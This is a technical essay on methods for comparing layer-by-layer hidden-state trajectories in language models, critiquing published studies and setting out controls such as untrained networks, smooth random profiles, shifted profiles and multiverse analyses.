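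Averaging over tokens makes the angles hard to interpret. If each token moves 1 unit in a common direction and 3 units in a random direction of its own at every layer, a single token's path turns by 84°. The average of five tokens turns by 69° and the average of 15 by 51°, because the random parts partly cancel. This might be why the reported turns are so far below 90°, and it means that prompts of different lengths have different expected turns. Longer reasoning prompts would turn less, so the reported gap could be too small. Extreme first tokens could bias the gap in either direction. Repeating the analysis on individual tokens, with prompts of equal length, would separate these possibilities.

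The untrained networks don't rule out such causes. The difference in turning between prompt types fell below 0.05 radians (about 3°) in these networks, which shows that the gap depends on training. But training also creates massive activations, so their effect would be absent from untrained networks too. Shuffling the order of the layers is a weaker test. It makes successive steps double back, with an average cosine of about −0.5 whatever the original path, so even a random walk, with its 90° turns, would easily look different from its shuffled version.

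Pandey and colleagues report longer paths for reasoning than for rewording, using raw distances pooled over all three models. Raw distances have no common unit across models, so the model with the largest hidden states contributes most to the pooled average. They also didn't correct for the growth in hidden-state length across layers, so that model's late layers may account for much of the result.

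Their claim of three phases rests on the adjacent-layer cosine, which in GPT-2 is 0.35–0.55 in the first phase ("encoding"), 0.70–0.85 in the second ("elaboration") and 0.60–0.70 in the third ("output preparation"). They present the phase boundaries as consistent across the models, but they used a formula to place the boundaries at one quarter and three quarters of the layers, so any three networks would match. Estimating the boundaries separately in each model would test whether they are consistent.

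The controls for the phases are also limited. Untrained networks had cosines above 0.92 at every layer, so training makes the layers change the states more, but this doesn't establish where one phase ends and another begins. Repeating the plots with other projection methods doesn't test the cosines, which were computed without a projection. The hidden states come from Hugging Face's list, so the last state in each model probably includes the final normalization. This would affect one of the only two cosines in GPT-2's last phase.

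One can also check the cosines against the turning angles. Each step forms a triangle with the origin, and adding up the triangles' angles gives a limit that holds for any path:

sum of angles between neighboring states ≤ 180° + sum of turning angles

For rewording prompts in GPT-2, 11 turns of about 18° limit the total angle between neighboring states to at most 375° over 12 steps. The average is therefore at most 31°, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.85, the top of the highest range reported for any phase. Either these prompts have a very different cosine profile from the others, or the two sets of numbers come from different hidden states. The caption that mentions "mock data" makes the second explanation more plausible.

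The results for ambiguous words contain smaller inconsistencies. The paper reports that the distance between two senses of a word in GPT-2 grows from 0.11 to 0.67, which is a factor of 6.1, but it gives the factor as 5.6. It also places the start of the separation at about layer 5 in the text and at 22% of depth in a table, although layer 5 of 12 is at 42%.

### A common path for unrelated texts

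In *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2025) avoided token averaging by following only the last token. They cut Thoreau's *Walden* into thousands of 50-token pieces and ran them through GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers and a width of 1,024. The paths clustered tightly around their average path.

They then tried to predict a token's later position from its current one. At each layer they found the main directions of the whole bundle and how far it extended along each. To predict a token's position at a later layer, they expressed its current position in the current directions, stretched each coordinate by as much as the bundle had stretched, and rotated the result to the later directions. A linear classifier could barely tell predicted positions from real ones, with accuracies of 46–61% where guessing gives 50%. The predicted positions as a group therefore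 resembled the real ones, but individual tokens missed their predicted positions by errors that grew exponentially with depth.

Sarfati and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama 2 7B, but the typical error grew by about 14% per layer, compared with 9% in GPT-2 Medium. Over the full depth, these rates imply growth by factors of about 75 and 9, so the two models still differ when compared at the same relative depth. They follow the same form of equation, which is weaker agreement than following the same trajectory.

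A common path is also weak evidence of how a network processes language. Random strings of tokens followed a path similar to that of text from *Walden*, although a linear classifier could separate the two groups at every layer. Sarfati and colleagues suggest that meaning lies in the deviations from the average path. This is a reason to report the average path and the deviations separately when comparing models.

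In an untrained GPT-2, Sarfati and colleagues found straight, nearly parallel paths, whereas Aubry and colleagues found untrained models less straight than trained ones. The way each group measured straightness may explain the difference. Sarfati and colleagues judged it from plots of a few main directions, and Aubry and colleagues computed it from all coordinates. A random walk's progress toward its own endpoint,

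(h(l) − h(0)) · (h(L) − h(0)) / ‖h(L) − h(0)‖²,

averages l/L, so it advances evenly. If the plot's main axis points toward the endpoint, and all texts receive nearly the same updates, they will appear as straight parallel lines even though each path turns by 90° at every layer. Straightness should therefore be measured before projection.

Sarfati and colleagues also noticed that the last layer of Mistral 7B and of two small Llama 3.2 models didn't fit their equation, and they suspect fine-tuning is the cause. The final normalization could also be the cause, since they mention excluding it only when describing GPT-2, but that wouldn't explain why they saw no such anomaly in Llama 2 7B.

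### Whole layers as points

The same measures apply to representation paths, in which each point is a whole layer. Lange and colleagues measure the distance between layers as the arccosine of CKA, which they call angular CKA. Under this distance, each layer's table of inner products is a point on a sphere, and the shortest path (geodesic) between two layers is an arc of a great circle.

Rescaling two layers so that their tables have equal size, then joining their hidden states side by side, gives the table at the midpoint of that arc. Representing the midpoint can take as many coordinates as both layers have together, so a network of fixed width may be unable to follow the shortest route exactly.

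For three successive layers a, b and c, the turn at b follows from three CKA scores:

cos(turn) = (CKA(a,b) CKA(b,c) − CKA(a,c)) / (√(1 − CKA(a,b)²) √(1 − CKA(b,c)²))

Lange and colleagues report turns near 90°, which random updates would also produce. With the random updates from the section on similarity scores, each 0.2 times as long as the original states, neighboring layers have CKA scores of 0.9615 and 0.9630. The score between the first and third layers is 0.9259, exactly the product of the other two, so the numerator is 0 and the turn is 90°.

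The random model is also relevant to their finding that residual networks of different depths and widths nearly coincide on relative depth. In this model, CKA between the starting layer and layer l is 1/(1 + lr²), where r is the relative size of an update. A 12-layer network with r = 0.2 and a 48-layer network with r = 0.1 both reach 0.81 at half depth and 0.68 at the end. Their distances from the input coincide at every shared relative depth, even though the updates are random. Their path lengths differ, at about 175° in the shallower network and 351° in the deeper one, whereas two networks following the same smooth curve would have nearly equal path lengths.

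Progress in VGG networks depended more on absolute depth, but this result is inconclusive because these networks lack the running state that keeps neighboring layers similar. The distance to the correct labels is stronger evidence, since random updates would not bring a network closer to them.

To combine both distances, Lange and colleagues project each layer onto the geodesic from the input a to the labels b. The nearest point on the arc to layer x lies at an angle φ from the input, where

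tan φ = (CKA(x,b) − CKA(x,a) CKA(a,b)) / (CKA(x,a) √(1 − CKA(a,b)²))

Progress is φ divided by the full length of the arc, arccos CKA(a,b). Suppose the CKA between the input and labels is 0.1, and a layer has a CKA of 0.5 with the input and 0.3 with the labels. Then φ is 27° on an arc of 84°, so the layer is 32% of the way from the input to the labels. But it lies 56° from the nearest point on the arc, so a progress curve should be shown with each layer's distance from the arc.

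*Deep Networks as Paths on the Manifold of Neural Representations* (Lange, Kwok and colleagues, 2023), a later version of the work, reports systematic relationships between a network's depth and width and the properties of its path. The overlap among residual networks therefore doesn't show that path measures are generally independent of network size.

Projected progress requires a different target for language models, because they have no small set of class labels. If the target is each model's own last layer, every model reaches 100% by construction, and only the route can differ. A fixed external target, such as a table of similarities between the texts' actual continuations, would also show whether one model gets closer to the target than another.

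## Checking whether an agreed shape survives controls and other reasonable choices

Two networks' depth profiles may agree because the networks process text in similar ways, or because the analysis would make almost any two profiles agree. Controls estimate how much agreement to expect from unrelated networks. Repeating the analysis with other reasonable choices shows whether the agreement depends on a particular choice.

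### Why shuffling inputs does not test a depth profile

The usual check on a similarity score is a permutation test, which pairs the two models' inputs at random and recomputes the score many times. This tests whether the models arrange the same inputs alike. It can't test a profile such as average step length, because shuffling the inputs doesn't change either model's averages, so two profiles that correlate at 0.97 will still do so after every shuffle.

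A correlation of 0.97 is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose one profile rises in a straight line with relative depth x, and the other rises as x². Between 0 and 1, the covariance of x and x² is 1/4 − 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/12, and their variances are 1/12 and 4/45. Their correlation is

(1/12) / √(1/12 × 4/45) = √(15/16) ≈ 0.97

The first profile rises steadily, while three quarters of the second profile's rise occurs in the second half of the network. With 13 evenly spaced layers, the correlation between the two profiles is 0.96, and a standard test gives a p-value below one in a million.

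The textbook test treats the 13 layers as independent observations, but neighboring layers usually have similar values. If a and b are the correlations between neighboring values in the two profiles, n layers carry roughly as much information as

n (1 − ab) / (1 + ab)

independent ones. With a and b both at 0.9, the 29 states of Qwen2.5-1.5B count as about three. For three independent points, a correlation of 0.97 has a p-value of 0.16.

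### Why shuffled layer order is too weak a control

Shuffling the layers of one profile destroys its smoothness as well as its match to the other profile. For 13 layers, correlations with shuffled profiles average 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√12, or 0.29. The correlation between the straight line and the parabola is more than three standard deviations above 0, as it would be for most pairs of steadily rising profiles. Pandey and colleagues report that shuffling removed the steady rise in their convergence index, but shuffling would remove the rise from any increasing curve.

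Statisticians have long known this problem from random walks. The correlation between two long, independent random walks has a standard deviation of nearly 0.5, but shuffling the points of a 29-point walk gives an estimate of 0.19. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (2026) applies the shuffling test to such walks, with 300 pairs at each sample size, to measure how far off the test's p-values are. Testing the walks' steps instead is valid because the steps are independent.

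It therefore helps to compare the changes from layer to layer as well as the values. The straight-line profile changes by the same amount at every layer, so its changes don't vary and can't correlate with the parabola's. The changes in a real profile may also be smooth, so this comparison doesn't replace a control.

### Random and shifted profiles that stay smooth

A better control generates thousands of random profiles that are as smooth as one network's real profile, and counts how many match the other network's profile as well as the real one does. One common method splits a series into waves of different frequencies, shifts each wave by a random amount and recombines them. *EEG-to-fMRI synthesis of task-evoked and spontaneous brain activity* (2025) notes that these Fourier surrogates keep the original series' autocorrelation, but may give false positives if its statistical properties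 change along the series. Depth profiles run this risk because their first and last layers often behave unlike the middle ones. The method also treats the profile as a loop, with the last layer next to the first. Random walks with realistic step sizes avoid the loop. Removing the straight-line trend from every profile first limits the comparison to bends.

Another option is to keep the real profiles and shift one of them along the depth axis. *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series* (2020) compares the association at the true alignment with the associations after shifts of up to N steps in either direction. Its conservative version can reject independence at the 5% level only if N is at least 19 and the true alignment gives a stronger association than every shift. Those shifts would use up 38 layers, and the comparison needs more layers beyond that. With 29 states and N = 10,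 nine remain to compare and the smallest possible p-value is 1/11, or 0.09.

*False positive control in time series coincidence detection* (2025) avoids losing data when shifting a series by moving the values pushed off one end to the other. Neuroscientists use a similar idea for maps of the brain's surface, which also vary smoothly. *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model* (2026) rotates each map on a sphere, which preserves how similar neighboring points are. Unlike a sphere, a network has two ends, so wrapping a profile around puts the output layer next to the embedding and creates a jump.

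Shifting one profile against the other is a useful check even without a p-value. If the straight line and the parabola are shifted against each other by a fifth of the depth, their correlation over the remaining four fifths is 0.97 in one direction and 0.99 in the other. Their agreement therefore doesn't show which layers correspond. Agreement supports a claim that two networks do something at the same depth only if it falls when the profiles are shifted.

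### Untrained networks

Random profiles don't account for the architecture, which can give a profile its shape before any training. An untrained network with the same layers, width and starting distribution of weights shows how much of the shape comes from the architecture. It is best to use several random starts, and to compare trained networks with untrained ones as well as with each other. If trained Qwen2.5 matches untrained GPT-2 as well as it matches trained GPT-2, the agreement between the two trained models doesn't show that they learned anything in common.

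Comparisons with untrained models have given mixed results. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) tracked effective rank, a measure of how many directions the hidden states vary in. In Pythia, SmolLM2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models, it fell in the middle layers and rose later. The profile was nearly flat before training, and the drop appeared and deepened as training went on. In *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026), an untrained Qwen2-0.5B already had the U-shaped curve often seen in trained models, in which the output depends more on the beginning and end of a text than on its middle. That curve runs over token positions, not layers. When the text consisted of 300-token documents, sharp spikes at their boundaries appeared only after training.

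In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (May 2026), Fernando and Guitchounts separated learned from architectural structure more systematically. They computed each layer's Jacobian, the matrix that describes how a small change to the layer's input changes its output, for 1,000 text samples in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. For OLMo, they also did this before training and partway through it.

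One of their measures is self-alignment, the overlap between the 64 input directions to which a layer responds most strongly and the 64 corresponding output directions. It is 1 for a symmetric matrix and about 0.016 for unrelated directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions. In trained Llama, it rises from about 0.04 at layer 2 to 0.70 at layer 29. OLMo's averages show how much of this kind of rise is present at the start of training.

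| OLMo 3 7B layers | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| 5–19 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| 20–31 | 0.98 | 0.86 |

The abstract describes the gradient as learned, but the main text more accurately calls it a joint product of architecture and training. Before training, self-alignment already rose by 0.34 from the early to the late layers, compared with 0.43 after training. Across the three groups, the untrained and trained averages correlate at 0.91. Training changed self-alignment most in the middle layers, so comparing only the direction of the trend would miss the learned part.

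Fernando and Guitchounts also multiplied the layers' Jacobians together to measure how many independent directions of change survive from the first layer to the last. The effective number was about 7 in Llama and 6 in Gemma. In OLMo it fell from 326 before training to 42 afterwards, a factor of about 8, although the paper describes the drop as two orders of magnitude. The true factor may be larger because the calculation kept at most 512 directions after each multiplication, which capped the untrained value.

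For other results, it was clearer which effects depended on training. Groups of coordinates with correlated values helped describe the layers' Jacobians better than random groups of the same sizes did. This held in all 32 layers of untrained OLMo, which showed the strongest effect of any model tested, so the groups alone are not evidence of learning. The layers also amplified changes to coordinates linked to several groups more than changes to other coordinates. This pattern was significant in none of the 32 layers before training, in 14 partway through and in 24 at the end.

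The study included an untrained version only for OLMo, so the split between learned and architectural structure in Llama and Gemma is an inference. The Jacobians also describe a token processed on its own, without attention to earlier tokens.

Comparison with an untrained network can't rule out artifacts that arise during training, such as massive activations. Networks trained on text with scrambled word order would be a useful further control, because they go through training without learning ordinary syntax.

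### Why models of one family are not independent evidence

Models in the same family usually share their training data, tokenizer, design and training recipe. A profile that appears in Pythia-160M, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B may come from any of these shared features. With m models per family and a correlation ρ between models within a family, n models count as roughly n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. For example, twelve models from three families of four, with a correlation of 0.8 within families, count as about 3.5 independent models.

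Counting pairs instead of models makes the sample look even larger. Usama and Chang's 91 pairs, for example, came from 14 models. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) is a clearer case. It compared language models with 17 vision models on 1,024 images and their captions, and one of its predictions about three sizes of LLaMA-1 held in all 51 comparisons. But as Shi, Han and colleagues point out, the predicted order of the three sizes was the same for every vision model. The 51 comparisons therefore tested only one ordering, which a random guess would get right one time in six.

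Counting each family once is stricter. If every family has an even chance of showing an effect by accident, five families must all show it for the one-sided p-value (1/32) to fall below 0.05. Few trajectory studies include that many families.

Model families can also differ greatly. *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (2026) reports correlations between its monitoring score and layer order of −0.09 to 0.14 in Pythia models, 0.37 to 0.63 in OLMo, and 0.86 to 0.94 in EuroBERT-210M. Someone who had studied only Pythia, at any number of sizes, would have concluded that the score had little relation to layer order.

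The best protection is to choose the corrections, depth axis and tolerance without using one of the model families, then write down a prediction for that family and test it once. Shi and colleagues did something close to this. They correlated language-model size with the highest CKA over all pairs of layers. In BLOOMZ, the trend with size vanished after calibration, which rescales a score so that values typical of randomly paired inputs count as zero. They worked out an explanation and recorded predictions for other families before scoring those models.

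| Family | Sizes | Highest CKA, uncalibrated | Highest CKA, calibrated | Mid depth, calibrated | Last layer, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 5 | 0.89 | −0.02 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| LLaMA-1 | 3 | 0.68 | −0.85 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Pythia | 7 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.80 |

The trend dropped in LLaMA-1 as predicted. It barely moved in Pythia, where a drop of at least 0.10 was predicted. Without Pythia, the loss of the trend would have looked general. The two right-hand columns also show that this loss depended on taking the highest score over layers, since every family kept a positive trend at a fixed depth.

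Size trends in LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA also can't separate the effect of depth from that of width, because both grow with model size. A trend across two sizes may not hold when a third is added. OpenLLaMA 7B had a higher last-layer CKA than OpenLLaMA 3B for only 29% of the vision models, but adding the 13B model made the trend positive.

### A copy with a known answer

The controls so far test whether an analysis finds agreement where there is none. It may also fail to find agreement that exists, and a copy of a real trajectory can reveal this. Starting from GPT-2 Small's 13 states per token:

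1. Multiply every state by the same rotation.
2. Append 768 zeros to each state, which gives it the width of Qwen2.5-1.5B.
3. Insert the midpoint between each pair of successive states, which gives 25 states and 24 steps.

The copy follows exactly the same path as the original, in twice as many steps and in different coordinates. A sound analysis should therefore show that the two have the same shape.

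| Measure | Original | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| CKA with the original at its own layers | 1 | 1 |
| Path length | P | P |
| Average step length | P/12 | P/24 |
| Sum of turns | 495° | 495° |
| Average turn | 45° | 21.5° |
| Adjacent-layer cosine, for states of equal length | 0.60 | 0.89 |

CKA stays at 1 because neither the rotation nor the zeros change any inner product between inputs. The average turn falls because the copy's path goes straight through each midpoint. This adds 12 turns of 0° to the original 11, so the copy's average is 11/23 of the original's. Someone comparing average turns would wrongly conclude that the copy is much straighter.

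Standardizing each coordinate breaks the match even at the original layers. Standardization shrinks a dominant direction only when it lies along one coordinate, and the rotation may have spread it over all of them. In the earlier example, where one coordinate has a variance of 900 and the other 767 have a variance of 1, a rotation that spreads the dominant direction evenly over all 768 lowers CKA between the two standardized tables to 0.07. The added zeros have no variance, so the software must skip them to avoid dividing by zero. An analysis that fails this check can still compare networks in their original trained coordinates, but it can't support a claim about shape that is meant to hold in any coordinates.

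Matching by relative depth passes this control automatically, because inserting midpoints stretches the path evenly. A second copy repeats the last state 12 times, which leaves the original layers at their original numbers, so the correct match is by layer number rather than relative depth. Running the analysis on both copies shows which of these two ways of matching layers it assumes.

Partial and absent agreement need their own test cases. Adding independent noise with the same covariance pattern as the states and half their typical length should lower CKA from 1 to 1/(1 + 0.5²) = 0.80, if inputs far outnumber coordinates. Randomizing each step's direction while keeping its length produces an unrelated path with the same step-length profile. *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model* set a good precedent by testing its whole procedure on a stand-in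 model before analyzing the real one. The stand-in had two modes, one with the brain-like maps the study was looking for and one without them.

### Running every reasonable combination

Even an analysis that passes these controls involves choices that other researchers would make differently. A multiverse analysis runs every defensible combination of those choices and reports all the results. *Mapping the Multiverse of Latent Representations* (2024) applies this method to the representations that networks learn. It varies the model, the training details and the data, and includes only options that are compatible with one another. The number of combinations grows quickly. In *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026), one brain-imaging analysis of 363 people had 480 versions.

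This example uses two constructed networks that are small enough to check by hand. Network A has four layers and network B has eight. In both networks, the two inputs start at (0, 5) and (0, −5). The table gives the steps for the first input, and the steps for the second are the same except that the sign of the second coordinate is reversed. B takes two identical steps in each quarter of its depth.

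| Quarter of depth | A's step | Length | Each of B's two steps | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (8, 15) | 17 | (24, 7) | 25 |
| Second | (5, 12) | 13 | (15, 8) | 17 |
| Third | (6, 8) | 10 | (12, 9) | 15 |
| Fourth | (3, 4) | 5 | (0, 10) | 10 |

The first coordinate contains the movement both inputs share, and the second contains their movement apart. The inputs separate fastest at the start in A and at the end in B.

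Two options for each of four choices give 16 results:

- **Correction:** leave the states as they are, or subtract each layer's mean.
- **Depth axis:** compare the same quarters of depth, or A's four steps with B's first four.
- **Measure:** use step length, or step length divided by the length of the state before the step.
- **Summary:** correlate the profiles, or check whether both have their largest value in the same half of the range compared.

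| Correction | Measure | Correlation, relative depth | Correlation, layer number | Same half, relative depth | Same half, layer number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Step length | 0.97 | 0.86 | Yes | Yes |
| Layer mean subtracted | Step length | −1.00 | −0.90 | No | No |
| None | Step ÷ state length | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes | Yes |
| Layer mean subtracted | Step ÷ state length | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes | Yes |

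Twelve of the 16 results in the table indicate agreement, but that majority is a poor guide because all 16 come from the same two networks and so are not separate replications. Each correlation is also computed from only four points.

Comparing results that differ in a single choice is more useful. Switching the depth axis or the summary never changes the conclusion. When the measure is step length, subtracting the mean reverses the conclusion because it removes the shared movement, which dominates most of B's steps. Dividing by state length restores the agreement. After the mean is subtracted, B's steps lengthen from 7 to 10, but its states lengthen from 5 to 73, so the ratio falls from 1.4 to 0.16. This ratio falls in any network whose states grow faster than its steps, whatever the network does with its inputs.

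The relevant rows depend on the claim. Only the second row measures whether inputs move apart at the same depths in both networks, and it shows that they do not. The first row supports the claim that steps get shorter with depth. The general claim that the trajectories have the same shape has no single answer here.

Every cell should also have its own control value from untrained networks or smooth random profiles, since 0.97 means little in a cell where controls reach 0.95. Choosing the best cell afterwards makes false findings more likely. If 16 results were independent and each had a 5% chance of passing by accident, at least one would pass 56% of the time. That chance would be lower if the results were related, but anyone who reports the best result should still compare it with the best result from each control.

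### A reversal from dropping one step

Shi and colleagues document such a reversal in pretrained models. They compared the middle layers of five BLOOMZ models, from 0.56 to 7.1 billion parameters, with those of the 17 vision models. They ran the analysis twice, once clipping the states before scaling each to length 1 and once only scaling them. They subtracted the average score of randomly paired inputs from every similarity score. Then they computed the rank correlation between similarity and language-model size for each vision model and averaged the 17 correlations.

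| Preprocessing | CKA trend | Neighbor-overlap trend | Average CKA | Average neighbor overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping and length normalization | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.113–0.130 | 0.034–0.041 |
| Length normalization only | −1.00 | −0.92 | 0.007–0.014 | 0.018–0.024 |

Larger language models appear more similar to vision models with clipping and less similar without it. Without clipping, CKA falls with every increase in language model size for all 17 vision models. Both analyses use the same models, layers, images and captions, so a researcher who ran only one would have no sign that the other gives the opposite result.

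The evidence for either trend is limited. The p-values are 0.117 and 0.025 with clipping (one-sided) and 0.017 and 0.033 without it (two-sided), none corrected for multiple tests. The similarities are also low, and a drop from 0.014 to 0.007 can give a rank correlation of −1.00. These are trends over model size at one depth, so they don't show that a depth profile would reverse too.

Clipping raises average CKA roughly tenfold, which suggests that extreme values hide most of the similarity that CKA can detect in these models. The downward trend might therefore reflect how extreme values change with model size. Trying several caps and plotting each model's largest coordinates could test this. At a minimum, a study that clips should also report the unclipped result, as *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) does for its measurements of hidden-state correlations between tokens.

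### Choices and the checks that expose them

| Choice | Agreement it can create | Agreement it can erase | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording the last state after the final normalization | The same jump at the end of both paths | A matching last step, if only one network's state is normalized | Capture the state before normalization |
| Averaging over tokens | Texts arranged by length, because of an extreme first token | Movements that cancel between tokens | Repeat with single tokens and without the first |
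| Subtracting each layer's mean | A match between networks that move all inputs by different amounts | A path that all inputs share | Report the shared fraction of movement |
| Clipping extreme values | A trend that is absent or reversed without clipping | Movement beyond the cap | Repeat without clipping and with several caps |
| Standardizing each coordinate | Equal variance in every layer and network | The match between a network and its rotated copy | Analyze a rotated copy |
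| Scoring layers with CKA | A high score from one direction or a few inputs | Similarity hidden by an extreme direction in one network | Remove the direction or inputs and score again |
| Dividing steps by state length | A decline wherever states grow faster than steps | Equal steps in networks whose states grow at different rates | Plot steps and state lengths separately |
| Matching by relative depth | Overlap between paths made of random updates | First layers that do the same job | Analyze copies with midpoints and with a repeated last state |
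| Warping the depth axis freely | A match between almost any two profiles with one peak | A real match in timing, if the warp follows noise | Warp the controls under the same limit |
| Averaging turns over layers | Equal averages for paths with different total turning | A match between one curve and the same curve in smaller steps | Analyze a copy with midpoints |
| Correlating two profiles | A high correlation between any two rising trends | The same shape at a different depth | Use untrained networks, smooth random profiles and shifts |
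| Counting every model separately | Apparent replication within one family | A pattern in small families, outnumbered by a large one | Count each family once and predict a held-out one |
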